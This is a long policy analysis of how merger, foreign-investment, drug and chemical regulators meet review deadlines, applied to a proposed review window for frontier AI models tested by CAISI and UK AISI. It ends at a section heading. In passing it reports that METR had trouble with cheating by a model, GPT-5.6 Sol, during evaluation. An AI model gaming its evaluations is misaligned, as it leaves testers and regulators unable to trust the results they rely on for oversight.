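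The delay lasted 14 days, from the first reports of the request to the release. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, so their contacts lasted at least 27 days. Neither side has said when government testers first had the model. A 30-day window might have been enough, but only if the preparatory talks took place during pre-notification and the testers had access from the first day.

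Test results probably mattered more for GPT-5.6 than in the Anthropic case. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". But he had reason to be polite to officials who would also handle his next model. His account fits with CAISI's small part in the decisions on GPT-5.6 if CAISI supplied the findings and more senior officials decided what to do with them.

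### What UK AISI's larger budget bought

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer points to a visible result of this gap in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies couldn't mention, particularly if it used classified methods. It also spends part of its budget on Chinese models. Even so, the difference is large for two institutes that test many of the same models.

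The extra money seems to have let UK AISI test models in more depth. It built its own simulated networks and can pay for ten long attempts by a model to attack them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that UK AISI has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model directly with earlier ones. A regulator can't acquire experienced staff and a stock of old results in the month that a notice arrives.

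The gap in computing may be smaller than it appears from the published figures. UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each of its harder hacking puzzles, while CAISI's limit on its own puzzles was 1 million "weighted" tokens. CAISI counts text that a model rereads at 2% of its length. In a long task, where the model rereads its earlier work at every step, 1 million weighted tokens could equal tens of millions of ordinary ones.

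Nothing published shows that UK AISI tests models faster than CAISI. UK AISI's Mythos Preview report appeared a week after the announcement, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 report appeared after 31 days. But UK AISI had early access and covered only hacking, while CAISI's assessment ranged from mathematics to biological safeguards. A regulator with UK AISI's resources could probably examine several dangers in parallel, which would save weeks if it had a separate team for each. It would still have to wait for the developer to provide the model.

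### Tests that depend on the developer

The American and British tests of American models were voluntary. The developer decided whether to take part, which version to provide and often how long before launch to provide it. Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 but did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, a difference that eWeek found hard to explain. Tests that never took place have no duration, so the record over-represents cases in which a willing company and an experienced tester had already agreed on how to work together.

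Some of the durations may also understate the time testers needed. If a developer provides a model three weeks before launch, the testers will report what they have after three weeks, even if they needed six. The GLM-5.2 test avoids this problem because Z.ai controlled neither the access nor the timetable. But CAISI also worked without the developer's staff to explain the model, which could have made a test of the same depth slower.

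Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. OpenAI did not use that right to change METR's findings, and the two had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidentiality. METR still warned readers against treating the work as robust formal oversight.

A law could improve on this by requiring access on the day of filing and protecting the testers' right to report what they find, but it couldn't as easily require companies' goodwill. After the export controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access, a large amount of computing power and technical staff to work alongside its testers. OpenAI's experts had also stayed in Washington. Such help can save days when a result is puzzling or a test harness fails. A company that sent only what the law required,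 or a small one with no engineers to spare, would leave the testers to solve those problems themselves, and its review could take much longer than any in the published record.

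## How merger, foreign investment and drug trial reviewers keep to their deadlines

American merger reviewers received notice of 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025 and had 30 days to respond to most of them. They can handle that many because they use the 30 days mainly to pick out the few deals that need a closer look, which the law gives them more time to review. European merger reviewers and the officials who screen foreign investment in the United States also work in two stages. These agencies' records are better evidence of how fast an agency can sort filings than of how fast it can decide a hard case.

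The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share the review of American mergers and publish their figures in the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) and, for second-phase cases, from its separate merger statistics. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together nine federal agencies under the Treasury and reports to Congress each year.

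| Filing | First window | If the agency stays silent | Filings in the latest year | Share that gets a deeper review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notice | 30 days | The deal may go ahead | 2,006 (fiscal 2025) | 2.1% |
| EU merger notification | 25 working days | The law treats the deal as approved | 384 (2025) | 0.8% (2024) |
| CFIUS notice | 45 days | The deal has no protection from later action | 207 (2025) | 55% |
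| CFIUS declaration, a short form | 30 days | As above | 140 (2025) | 26% had to file a full notice |

### US mergers

Until the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies could complete a merger before officials had reviewed it properly, and courts were often unwilling to break up the combined company afterwards. Congress therefore required companies to file a notice and wait before merging.

Both agencies read each notice, but only one investigates any given deal. In fiscal 2025 they opened initial investigations into 189 of the 1,944 deals they had authority to question further. In 41 cases they issued a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and may complete the deal if the agency has taken no action by then.

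To stop a deal, an agency generally has to win in court. One federal court blocked Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, a rival in heart valves, but another rejected the FTC's attempt to block the investment firm GTCR's purchase of Surmodics. Altogether the agencies acted against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act.

The system coped when the number of deals more than doubled, from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in 2021. Second requests rose only from 48 to 66, and their share fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, then to 1.6% in 2022. The extra deals may have been less worrying than usual, or the agencies may have had staff for only so many deep investigations and become more selective as notices piled up. The deadline record doesn't show which explanation is right, because a deal goes ahead if nobody questions it. Late work is easier to see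 where the product must wait until the review is finished, as in the new chemicals programme.

The record also does not show how long harmless deals wait. Companies can ask the agencies to end the 30 days early, and in fiscal 2016 the agencies agreed to 1,102 of 1,374 requests. They agreed to only eight of nearly 3,000 from fiscal 2022 to 2024, and to 265 of 911 in 2025.

The two agencies spent $462 million on antitrust work in fiscal 2025, about 17 times what the president requested for CAISI in 2027. That would pay for about 1,300 people at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 for a technical employee, though some of them would work on lawsuits and on cases unrelated to mergers. Filing fees brought in $564 million, more than the agencies spent.

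Sorting also depends on what a notice contains. The agencies introduced a longer form in February 2025, arguing that the previous one, nearly 50 years old, gave them too little information to review modern mergers. A federal court struck the new form down a year later, and the FTC has appealed. An AI law that left the contents of a notice vague could lead to the same dispute, and reviewers would have to spend part of each window asking for basic facts.

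### EU mergers

The European Commission has 25 working days for the first phase of a merger review, or 35 if a company offers commitments to solve a competition problem. Deals that raise serious doubts go on to a second phase of 90 working days, which can be extended.

Few mergers now reach a second-phase review. The European Commission opened three in 2024, compared with 18 in 2000, even though it received fewer notifications in 2000. In 2025 it used a simplified procedure for 88% of its decisions, approved nine deals with commitments and prohibited none.

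The Commission spent years reviewing mergers under its full procedure, and had received nearly 1,200 notifications by the time it gave its first simplified approvals in 2000. That experience presumably helped officials decide which kinds of deal they could safely approve with less scrutiny. In 2024, the simplified procedure accounted for 351 of 390 unconditional first-phase approvals.

The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) found that the Commission's decisions had addressed competition concerns but that its resources were limited. An agency can therefore be short of staff and still clear hundreds of simple cases on time.

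### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. It may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a trial. The FDA can also let part of a trial go ahead, for example at lower doses, and it can impose a hold later if problems arise during the trial.

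These powers make a short window less risky than it would be for a finished product. The first trial of a new drug usually involves a few dozen people under close medical observation. If reviewers overlook a danger, only those people are exposed to it, and the FDA sees the results long before the company can sell the drug. Approval for sale requires a separate, much longer review.

The closest equivalent for AI is a release in stages, such as OpenAI's plan to give GPT-5.6 to 20 partners first. A regulator could use a 30-day window to decide on the limited release and continue its review while the partners used the model. It could also clear a model for ordinary use but hold back its hacking abilities, much as the FDA allows only the lower doses in a trial. Neither approach would work for a model with published weights.

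### Foreign investment

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. If the committee finds no unresolved threat to national security, the deal gets a "safe harbor", and the government will not normally reopen the case. If the committee doesn't answer, the company has no such protection. It can usually complete the deal anyway, but the president might later order it to sell what it bought. Because of that risk, many companies prefer to wait for an answer.

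A full notice to CFIUS starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more days, and in extraordinary circumstances it can add another 15, as it did for eight notices filed in 2025. If it refers a deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. Companies can instead file a shorter declaration, which CFIUS must respond to within 30 days.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 introduced declarations and lengthened the first review from 30 to 45 days. It let CFIUS charge up to $300,000 for a notice and hire staff under special authority. It also required CFIUS to comment on a draft notice within ten working days if the companies accept that CFIUS has jurisdiction.

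The extra 15 days seem to have helped at first, but they did not permanently relieve the pressure on reviewers. The share of notices that went on to an investigation fell from 69% in 2018 to 49% in 2019, and the share that companies withdrew fell from 29% to 13%. By 2022 the two shares had risen again, to 57% and 31%. This may be partly because from 2020 companies could file simple deals of all kinds as declarations, leaving harder ones among the notices.

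The hiring authority has probably helped too, but slowly. The Treasury didn't set up an in-house technical branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine investments until 2025, seven years after the reform. It still aims to expand the office that runs the reviews.

### How a window stretches

Agencies and companies have several ways to gain time without missing a deadline. The simplest is to talk before filing, which the European Commission encourages, according to the International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021). These talks can shorten the formal review because the company learns which markets worry officials and what data they want. But the talks have no time limit. The business lobby group ERT (2021) complained of "unjustifiably extended pre-notification" in the EU and wanted officials to agree a target timetable with companies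 at the outset.

Officials can also refuse to start the review period. A US merger notice has to be complete before the 30 days begin, and the European Commission can declare a notification incomplete. CFIUS can reject a notice even after accepting it, for instance if the facts prove contradictory, the deal changes materially or the companies fail to answer questions. It rejected only three notices in 2025, but the risk of rejection gives companies a strong reason to answer promptly.

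A demand for information can stop or restart the review clock. The European Commission can suspend the deadline if a company is late with its answers. Under a US second request, the final 30 days begin only when the companies have substantially complied, so they partly control how long the review takes. They may also claim to have complied when they have not. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay a $1.1 million penalty after the DOJ accused it of falsely certifying that its response was complete.

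The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* found that second-phase merger investigations in Europe took an average of 15.5 months in 2025, apparently counting from the announcement of the deal. The two phases together normally allow 115 working days, or a little over five months. The average covers only two cases, Liberty Media's purchase of the motorcycle-racing company Dorna Sports and Mars's purchase of the snack maker Kellanova. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that the European Commission cleared both unconditionally, without sending the companies formal objections.

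Deals that companies settled in the first phase by offering commitments took 11.9 months on average. The first phase lasts at most seven weeks in such cases, so about ten months fell outside the window. Officials were not responsible for all of that time, because companies need time to prepare a filing and, increasingly, the Commission will not approve a deal until they have found a buyer for the business they promised to sell.

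Companies under CFIUS review often gain time by withdrawing a notice and refiling it, which starts a new 45-day review. They did this with 51 of the 207 notices filed in 2025. The share rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). In most cases CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. An AI developer whose model failed a test on day 50 would probably also rather refile and repair the safeguards than receive an objection.

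Withdrawals are much rarer in Europe, where companies withdrew about 2% of notifications during the first phase between 1990 and May 2025. This may be partly because European officials can take the time they need in pre-notification. CFIUS usually comments on a draft within a week or so, which leaves less room for long talks before filing. If legislators limited pre-notification for AI models but not refiling, the delay might move to refiling.

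CFIUS can also meet its deadline for a declaration without deciding the case. In 2025 it told the companies in 11 of 140 cases that it could not reach a conclusion, and it asked for a full notice in another 36. A third of the declarations therefore got a response on time but no clearance, and any company that then filed a notice faced another 45 to 90 days.

### One deal from first draft to decision

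These delays add up. Suppose a Japanese company agrees to buy an American maker of industrial sensors and sends CFIUS a draft notice on 9 June 2025. Officials comment after five working days, the company files the formal notice on 26 June, and CFIUS accepts it three working days later. The comment and acceptance times are close to the committee's averages for the year.

The review begins on 1 July and leads to an investigation in August. In September, CFIUS asks the company to keep the sensor designs in the United States. By 26 September the investigation is almost over and the two sides have not agreed on terms, so the company withdraws its notice. CFIUS accepts a new one on 30 September. The next day federal funding runs out and the clock stops until 13 November. The two sides then agree on terms, and CFIUS clears the deal on 18 December.

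| Dates | Stage | Calendar days | Days on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–30 June | Draft, comments, formal filing and acceptance | 22 | 0 |
| 1 July–26 September | First review and most of an investigation | 88 | 88 |
| 27–29 September | Withdrawal and new filing | 3 | 0 |
| 30 September–18 December | Second review, with a 43-day shutdown | 80 | 37 |
| Total | | 193 | 125 |

The company has waited 193 days, more than twice the 90 days that the law normally allows for a review and an investigation, but CFIUS has still met every deadline. Its statistics would list one notice as withdrawn and refiled, and another as cleared within the first 45 days. Without the shutdown, the wait would have been 150 days. The example leaves out any talks before the first draft.

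The company and the deal in this example are invented, but the shutdown was real. It ran from 1 October to 12 November, and two further funding gaps in early 2026 brought the total to more than 120 days. The longest gap affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, yet it paused the whole committee's deadlines. A frontier model review that involved four or five agencies would face the same risk, unless the law let the other agencies continue when one had to stop.

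The committee's published figures exclude paused days, as Clifford Chance points out, but they show that officials tend to use all the time they have. The median declaration took 30 days, exactly the limit, and the median notice that closed in review took 45. Reviewers may finish some cases earlier, but the company still has to wait for other agencies to agree.

American merger figures are incomplete in a different way, because the agencies rarely explain how an investigation ended. The law firm Akin Gump (2026) counted 16 enforcement actions that the agencies reported in 2025, while second requests averaged more than 52 a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024. Many of the remaining investigations presumably ended without a public statement. An AI regulator would be easier to judge if it had to publish the number of calendar days from first contact to decision for every model.

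### What a frontier model regulator could borrow

The two-stage review is the most useful feature to copy. A regulator could spend the first 30 days deciding whether a model needs deeper testing, and let the developer proceed early if it doesn't. The second stage would need a time limit long enough for serious work and a clear rule on when the regulator may pause it. The proposed American AI Security Act broadly has this structure, but its 30-day second stage is short for a model that raises a new problem.

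Sorting easy filings from hard ones saves far less work when most are hard. Frontier model notices would resemble the largest mergers more than typical ones, because the law would already have excluded ordinary models. Of the 19 US deals worth more than $10 billion in fiscal 2025, ten led to an initial investigation and four to a second request. That second-request rate, 21%, is ten times the overall rate. CFIUS may be an even closer comparison, since it reviews security risks and often new technology. It investigates more than half of its notices.

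A simplified procedure could still help with minor updates, such as a cheaper version of a model the regulator has already reviewed. Deciding which updates count as minor would be difficult. The European Commission had handled nearly 1,200 merger cases when it began simplified approvals. A regulator that received ten notices a year would need about 120 years to handle as many, so it would have to define its categories from test results and expert judgement, and correct them when a supposedly minor update turned out to be dangerous.

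Merger reviewers also have more settled methods than AI evaluators. They can start from sales figures, market shares and decades of court rulings, and the companies' lawyers know roughly what evidence reviewers will accept. AI evaluators are still working out how to interpret their own results, as METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A case officer can't quickly sort a notice into "routine" or "serious" if even specialists are unsure of the main measurement.

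Filings also arrive unevenly. Monthly US merger notices ranged from 75 in March 2025 to 225 in November 2024. The agencies can handle some of this variation because they have hundreds of staff and most notices need little work. A small AI office might have to do two full reviews at once, with no easy cases to set aside.

The cost of reviews would also be harder to spread. US merger fees range from $30,000 to $2.39 million, and nearly 2,000 deals share the cost. To cover the $27 million the president requested for CAISI, ten notices a year would each have to bring in $2.7 million. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small one might struggle. New York's method of dividing an office's costs among the large developers would give the office a steadier income, because the amount wouldn't depend on how many models they released.

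Two smaller CFIUS practices would be easier to apply to AI. CFIUS has begun a pilot programme that collects detailed information from regular investors before they file. A developer could likewise keep a standing file on its security, staff and testing methods, so that each notice covered only what was new about the model. As under the CFIUS rule on material changes, the regulator could also reject a notice and start again if the developer altered the model significantly during the window.

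Approving models with conditions would create work that lasts long after the window closes. CFIUS attached mitigation agreements to 15 of the notices it cleared in 2025, but by the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, most of them from earlier years. Its member agencies made 40 site visits to check on them. If an AI regulator cleared models on condition that developers kept certain safeguards, someone would have to keep testing those safeguards, and in a small office the same people would probably also be reviewing new notices.

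## Missed 90-day deadlines in the review of new chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to decide whether a company may make a new chemical in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews on time from 2017 to early 2022. The EPA's process is one of the closest existing parallels to an objection window for frontier models, because a small technical staff has to judge unfamiliar products, largely on evidence from their makers. The staff also has to reach a finding on every notice, whereas merger reviewers can let most deals pass without one.

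### What a company files and how EPA reviews it

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity and structure, planned uses, expected production amounts, by-products, disposal method and the number of workers likely to be exposed. The company must also submit the health and environmental data it holds. The Act, codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, otherwise requires only information the company has or can reasonably find out, so a company can often file without running any toxicity tests.

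EPA staff first check that the notice is complete. Specialists then estimate how toxic the chemical is, what happens to it in the environment and how much of it people would encounter. EPA typically produces six risk assessments for a single notice, and contractors draft much of the material. Officials then make a finding and decide on any restrictions.

If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start at once, even before the 90 days end. If EPA finds that the chemical does present such a risk, EPA must limit or ban it. EPA must also issue an order limiting or banning the chemical if the agency has too little information to judge the risk, or if people or the environment would be exposed to large amounts of it.

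EPA must issue any of these orders at least 45 days before the review period ends. In a 90-day review, that leaves 45 days to assess the chemical, choose restrictions and notify the company.

National Law Review's *EPA Proposes SNUR for Graphene Oxide* (2026) describes the outcome of EPA's review of two forms of graphene oxide. EPA compared them with similar substances and concluded that they might harm the lungs, but could not estimate the environmental hazard. On 21 April 2026 it issued an order allowing them on conditions that included respirators for some workers, a production limit for one form and no releases to water. Judging by the case numbers, EPA received the notices in fiscal year 2025, so the review took at least 200 days.

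### The 2016 amendment

Until June 2016, a company could start production 90 days after filing unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that about 20% of submissions received a formal finding. EPA "dropped" the other 80% from further review, and the companies could go ahead.

Congress then reversed the default rule. A company now has to wait until EPA makes a finding and takes any action the finding requires, even if the deadline has passed.

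EPA can extend the review for good cause, by up to 90 days in total. It must publish its reasons, and the extension can be challenged in court. By early 2023 it had used this power only once, because of a government shutdown.

If EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fees unless it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process. Even after a refund, EPA has to finish the review before production can begin. The penalty takes money from an agency that may be late because it is underfunded, and does little to compensate the company for lost sales.

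### Deadline performance since 2016

GAO counted calendar days from the receipt of a notice to the end of the review. The table lists GAO's figures for chemicals alongside those for genetically engineered microorganisms, which have the same 90-day review limit.

| Year of decision | Findings on new chemicals | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days | Microbial notices finished within 90 days |
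|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022, to 16 May | 20 | 0% | 90% | 65% |

The "less than 10 percent" figure is accurate, except for 2019. The average for chemicals, weighted by the number of findings, is about 8%. The table leaves out 2016 because GAO's data for that year cover only reviews under the new law, which had been in force for just 192 days by the end of December, so almost any review completed by then would look quick.

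Most reviews also took longer than the 180 days that the Act allows with the maximum extension. In May 2022, EPA was still working on 10% of the notices it had received in 2018.

Annual shares like these leave out unfinished reviews, many of which are already late, so they can overstate how often an agency meets its deadlines. They can also understate it in a year when the agency clears old cases, because each of those cases counts as late when it closes.

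EPA disputes that it missed the deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and officials told GAO that they had obtained suspensions in almost all cases. EPA found only 22 exceptions in six years and attributed them to data entry errors. GAO counts the suspended days, while EPA leaves them out, as CFIUS does with paused days.

Companies have a good reason to agree to a suspension. If EPA has too little information at the deadline, it must ban or restrict the chemical, so a company that insists on the deadline may get a worse decision. An AI developer could face the same choice if the regulator could object for lack of evidence. A suspension also lets EPA avoid the public explanation that a formal extension requires, and probably the refund.

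GAO's audit has no comparable on-time figure for the years before the amendment. Such a figure would mean something different anyway, because under the old law a case was resolved when the window closed, whether or not EPA had reached a view.

### The queue in 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025, 436 notices were pending. About 220 were in risk assessment and 71 had reached the stage at which officials choose restrictions. The remaining 145 were with the companies, which owed EPA more information or had yet to sign an order. EPA had completed 104 notices in the previous nine months. At that pace, it would have needed more than three years to clear the queue, even with no new notices.

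EPA made more progress on short applications, which are mostly for chemicals that a company will make in small quantities. Most have a 30-day review period. The number pending fell from 145 to 104 between February and July 2025, while the number of full notices rose from 432 to 436. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA put significant effort into the short applications in the first half of the year. The total queue can therefore shrink even if the number of harder cases does not.

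Bergeson & Campbell counts 154 premanufacture notices that EPA received in fiscal 2025 and 135 that it completed, including 21 that companies withdrew or EPA declared invalid. EPA completed 165 the year before. The firm nevertheless sees a promising sign in the 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, because they took less than six months on average, compared with several years for reviews in general. But no review in that group could have lasted more than 12 months, so the average was bound to be low.

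The newest counts show little change. *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm alert by Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026), reports that EPA had 571 submissions of all kinds pending on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counts only full notices. It reports that 416 of 453 had passed the 90-day mark by late May, and that 307 had been waiting for more than a year. If the proportions of July 2025 still held, about a third of the backlogged cases were waiting for the companies that submitted them, though the council describes the backlog as cases "pending at EPA".

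### Why reviews run late

The most direct cause is that EPA now has to make a finding on every notice. EPA says this increased its workload about fivefold. That estimate is probably too high, because although the number of findings rose fivefold, staff must have already done some work on the notices they used to drop. The number of valid notices EPA received also fell, from 450 in fiscal 2017 to 192 in fiscal 2024.

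Still, each finding takes more work than a decision to drop a case, because someone may challenge the finding. In March 2024 a federal appeals court struck down nine orders that had blocked companies from selling chemicals. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two non-governmental organisations sued EPA in August 2026 for approving two chemicals used in making semiconductors. Reviewers therefore have reason to write careful decisions whether they approve or block a chemical.

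Staffing barely changed while this work grew. The office that carries out the Act had about 300 full-time staff in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, although it needed an estimated 374. It also had to meet new deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market, and a reorganisation in October 2020 moved about 15% of the new chemicals reviewers to that work.

The shortage of human health assessors, whose work is critical to completing a review, was much worse than the overall staff shortage. In June 2022 the New Chemicals Division had two and hoped to have about 11. Notices would have queued for those two people however many other staff the division had, much as frontier model notices might queue for a regulator's only biologists. Hiring takes time to help, because senior colleagues must supervise new assessors for a long time before they can review a chemical alone.

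EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level from fiscal 2016 to 2022, then rose from $75.5 million to $124.2 million for 2023. EPA estimated that the new chemicals programme had half the resources it needed. The Act lets EPA recover up to 25% of its costs through fees, but the 2018 fee rule brought in only about 13% of EPA's cost estimate, which the agency called artificially low.

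More recently, some of EPA's research staff moved to the chemicals office to help with backlogged assessments, according to the agency's inspector general (National Law Review, *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026*, 2026). But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time posts from work under the Act. The authority to charge fees was due to lapse in September 2026, and Congress extended it only until 11 December (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

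Poor data systems waste some of the staff's time. The EPA inspector general's report *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that resource constraints affected recordkeeping and quality checks. The division did not track edits and kept records in several separate applications that staff often could not open, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. In September 2022, EPA awarded a contract to modernise its main review system.

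Incomplete submissions cause another large part of the delay. EPA said in an announcement that companies often leave out how many days a year they will use a chemical, whether it is a spray that could form a mist, or how they will dispose of it. When the details arrive late, staff have to redo the assessment, sometimes more than once, which delays other companies' notices. Between October 2024 and March 2025, EPA completed 80 of these repeat assessments and 178 first assessments.

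The companies are only partly to blame for this. One manufacturer told GAO that it was unsure what to submit because EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive. EPA said it lacked the staff to review chemicals and write new guidance at the same time. The staff shortage therefore led to unclear guidance, which led to poor submissions and more work for the same staff. EPA's December 2024 changes to its rules on notices may reduce delays, but opponents have challenged the new rules in court.

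Changes in policy seem to matter too. The share of findings that let a company start without restrictions has varied widely. These figures cover all notices, including those for microorganisms and for significant new uses of chemicals.

| Fiscal year | Valid notices received | Notices completed, including withdrawals | Share of findings without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 22% |
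| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 22% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 77% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 66% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 58% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 29% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 19% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 22% |

EPA probably changed how it judged new chemicals, since the chemicals themselves are unlikely to have become so much safer in 2019 and so much more dangerous by 2023. In 2021, for example, it stopped assuming in its reviews of existing chemicals that workers always use protective equipment. A clearance without restrictions also takes less work than an order, which may help explain why 2019 had the best on-time share in GAO's table. From 2021 to 2023, EPA completed 190 fewer notices than it received.

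EPA and its auditors disagree about which cause matters most. EPA blames a lack of resources. GAO accepts that resources were short but also faults EPA for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep staff. Congress had let the chemicals office hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules, but the office had hired none by the end of fiscal 2022. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) added that EPA needed a systematic way to manage the programme's performance. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, described that second audit as siding with the manufacturers.

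EPA drafted an improvement plan in 2024 without consulting manufacturers or working out what resources the plan would need, according to GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*. Better management could reduce rework and direct new staff to the right jobs, but two health assessors could hardly have kept up with some 200 notices a year even then.

### Costly delay or approval by silence

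Manufacturers see the record as a failure that keeps useful products off the market. They argue that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong people's exposure to an older danger. The head of EPA's chemicals office partly agreed in June 2022, telling a congressional committee that the delays had held back new chemicals and that companies sometimes design such chemicals to replace riskier ones.

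In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade group for specialty chemical makers, more than 60% of respondents reported reviews longer than a year, and 70% had cancelled projects because of delays. Nearly half said that delays were slowing work on alternatives to PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. SOCMA published the survey while lobbying Congress to change the Act, and its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. Companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. But the reports of long waits are easy to believe, given EPA's own queue.

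Health and environmental groups emphasize that the Act is meant to have EPA assess a chemical before people are exposed to it. In their view, the old system met its deadline by letting companies proceed without a finding that their products were safe. One such group told GAO that review speed was the wrong measure of EPA's performance, and that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start. A critic quoted by Chemical Processing adds that EPA rarely uses its power to demand tests. If so, reviewers may spend months estimating hazards that laboratory tests could have measured.

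"Approval by silence" fairly describes the old legal rule, but it may not describe what officials did. Some of the chemicals that EPA dropped may have been reviewed competently and raised no concern, while others may have gone through because nobody had time for them. The statistics don't distinguish between the two, so they can't show how many dangerous chemicals the old system let through.

The manufacturers' case also depends on the effects each delayed chemical would have had. A delay harms public health if the chemical would have replaced a more toxic one, but protects people if reviewers find that the chemical damages workers' lungs. EPA restricts most of the chemicals it reviews. In the first half of 2026, according to Duvall and colleagues, only 13 notices received a clean finding, two of them for microorganisms, and all the other findings led to orders. This suggests that the reviews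 change how companies use new chemicals, but not that every restriction was necessary.

### Why the effect of the default rule is hard to isolate

In 2016 Congress ended the default that let companies start on day 90 and, at the same time, required EPA to make a finding on every notice. EPA had been making findings on about a fifth of them. The late reviews that followed therefore can't be attributed to the change in default alone. EPA has never made findings on only a fifth of notices while every company waited for its permission, or on all notices while companies could still start on day 90, so no system has existed that would isolate the effect of the default.

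The amendment also gave EPA new work on existing chemicals and barred it from considering costs when it judges a risk. Companies then filed fewer notices, and successive administrations changed how strictly EPA assessed them.

The default may still matter, because officials have less reason to hurry when the product must wait. The long queue is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with the office having had to make five times as many findings with the same number of people.

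A duty to keep waiting doesn't make lateness inevitable. Microbial notices came under the same default and the same duty to make findings, yet EPA finished between 65% and 97% of them on time each year from 2017. It made only 13 to 40 findings a year on them, perhaps no more than a frontier model regulator would have to make. But only one of the 133 findings in that period led to restrictions, so most of the notices were probably far simpler to review than a new frontier model would be.

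## What fees and deadlines did to drug and device reviews

In fiscal year 2024, the FDA met all ten of its targets for timely drug reviews, each requiring it to finish at least 90% of a certain type of review on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Like EPA's chemicals staff, FDA reviewers judge unfamiliar products largely on evidence from the makers. But the FDA has had far more money for the task, because by 2001 drug companies' fees paid for about half of its drug review work. Its record suggests that fees can give a regulator enough staff to meet its deadlines, although this takes years, and that reviewers close to a deadline may miss dangers.

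### The bargain of 1992

From 1980 to 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to Olson (2002). AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions. Fees could pay for more reviewers, but the industry had opposed them for decades, and the FDA had doubted that they were wise or workable. Both accepted fees in 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act tied the money to faster reviews.

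Under the Act, a company generally pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug. Originally it also paid yearly fees for its factories and for each marketed drug that had no generic competitor. The FDA spends the money on drug reviews and, in return, commits to deciding a stated share of applications by target dates. The target for a standard drug was 12 months at first and fell to ten in 1997. The target is six months for a priority drug, one expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. Congress renews the Act every five years, after the FDA works out new targets with companies, patient groups and others.

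A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so it must keep waiting if the review runs late. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain that the FDA itself risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. They also point out that a late application can no longer count towards the target, so officials have less reason to hurry it than one that is still on time.

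The FDA can meet its target date without approving the drug, by telling the company what is wrong with the application. The company can then fix the problems and start another round of review. Among applications from fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority drugs and 68% of standard ones in the first round. An AI regulator would find a 60-day window much easier to meet if it could answer "not yet" instead of giving a final answer, but a developer might then wait through several windows.

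### Staff, money and review times

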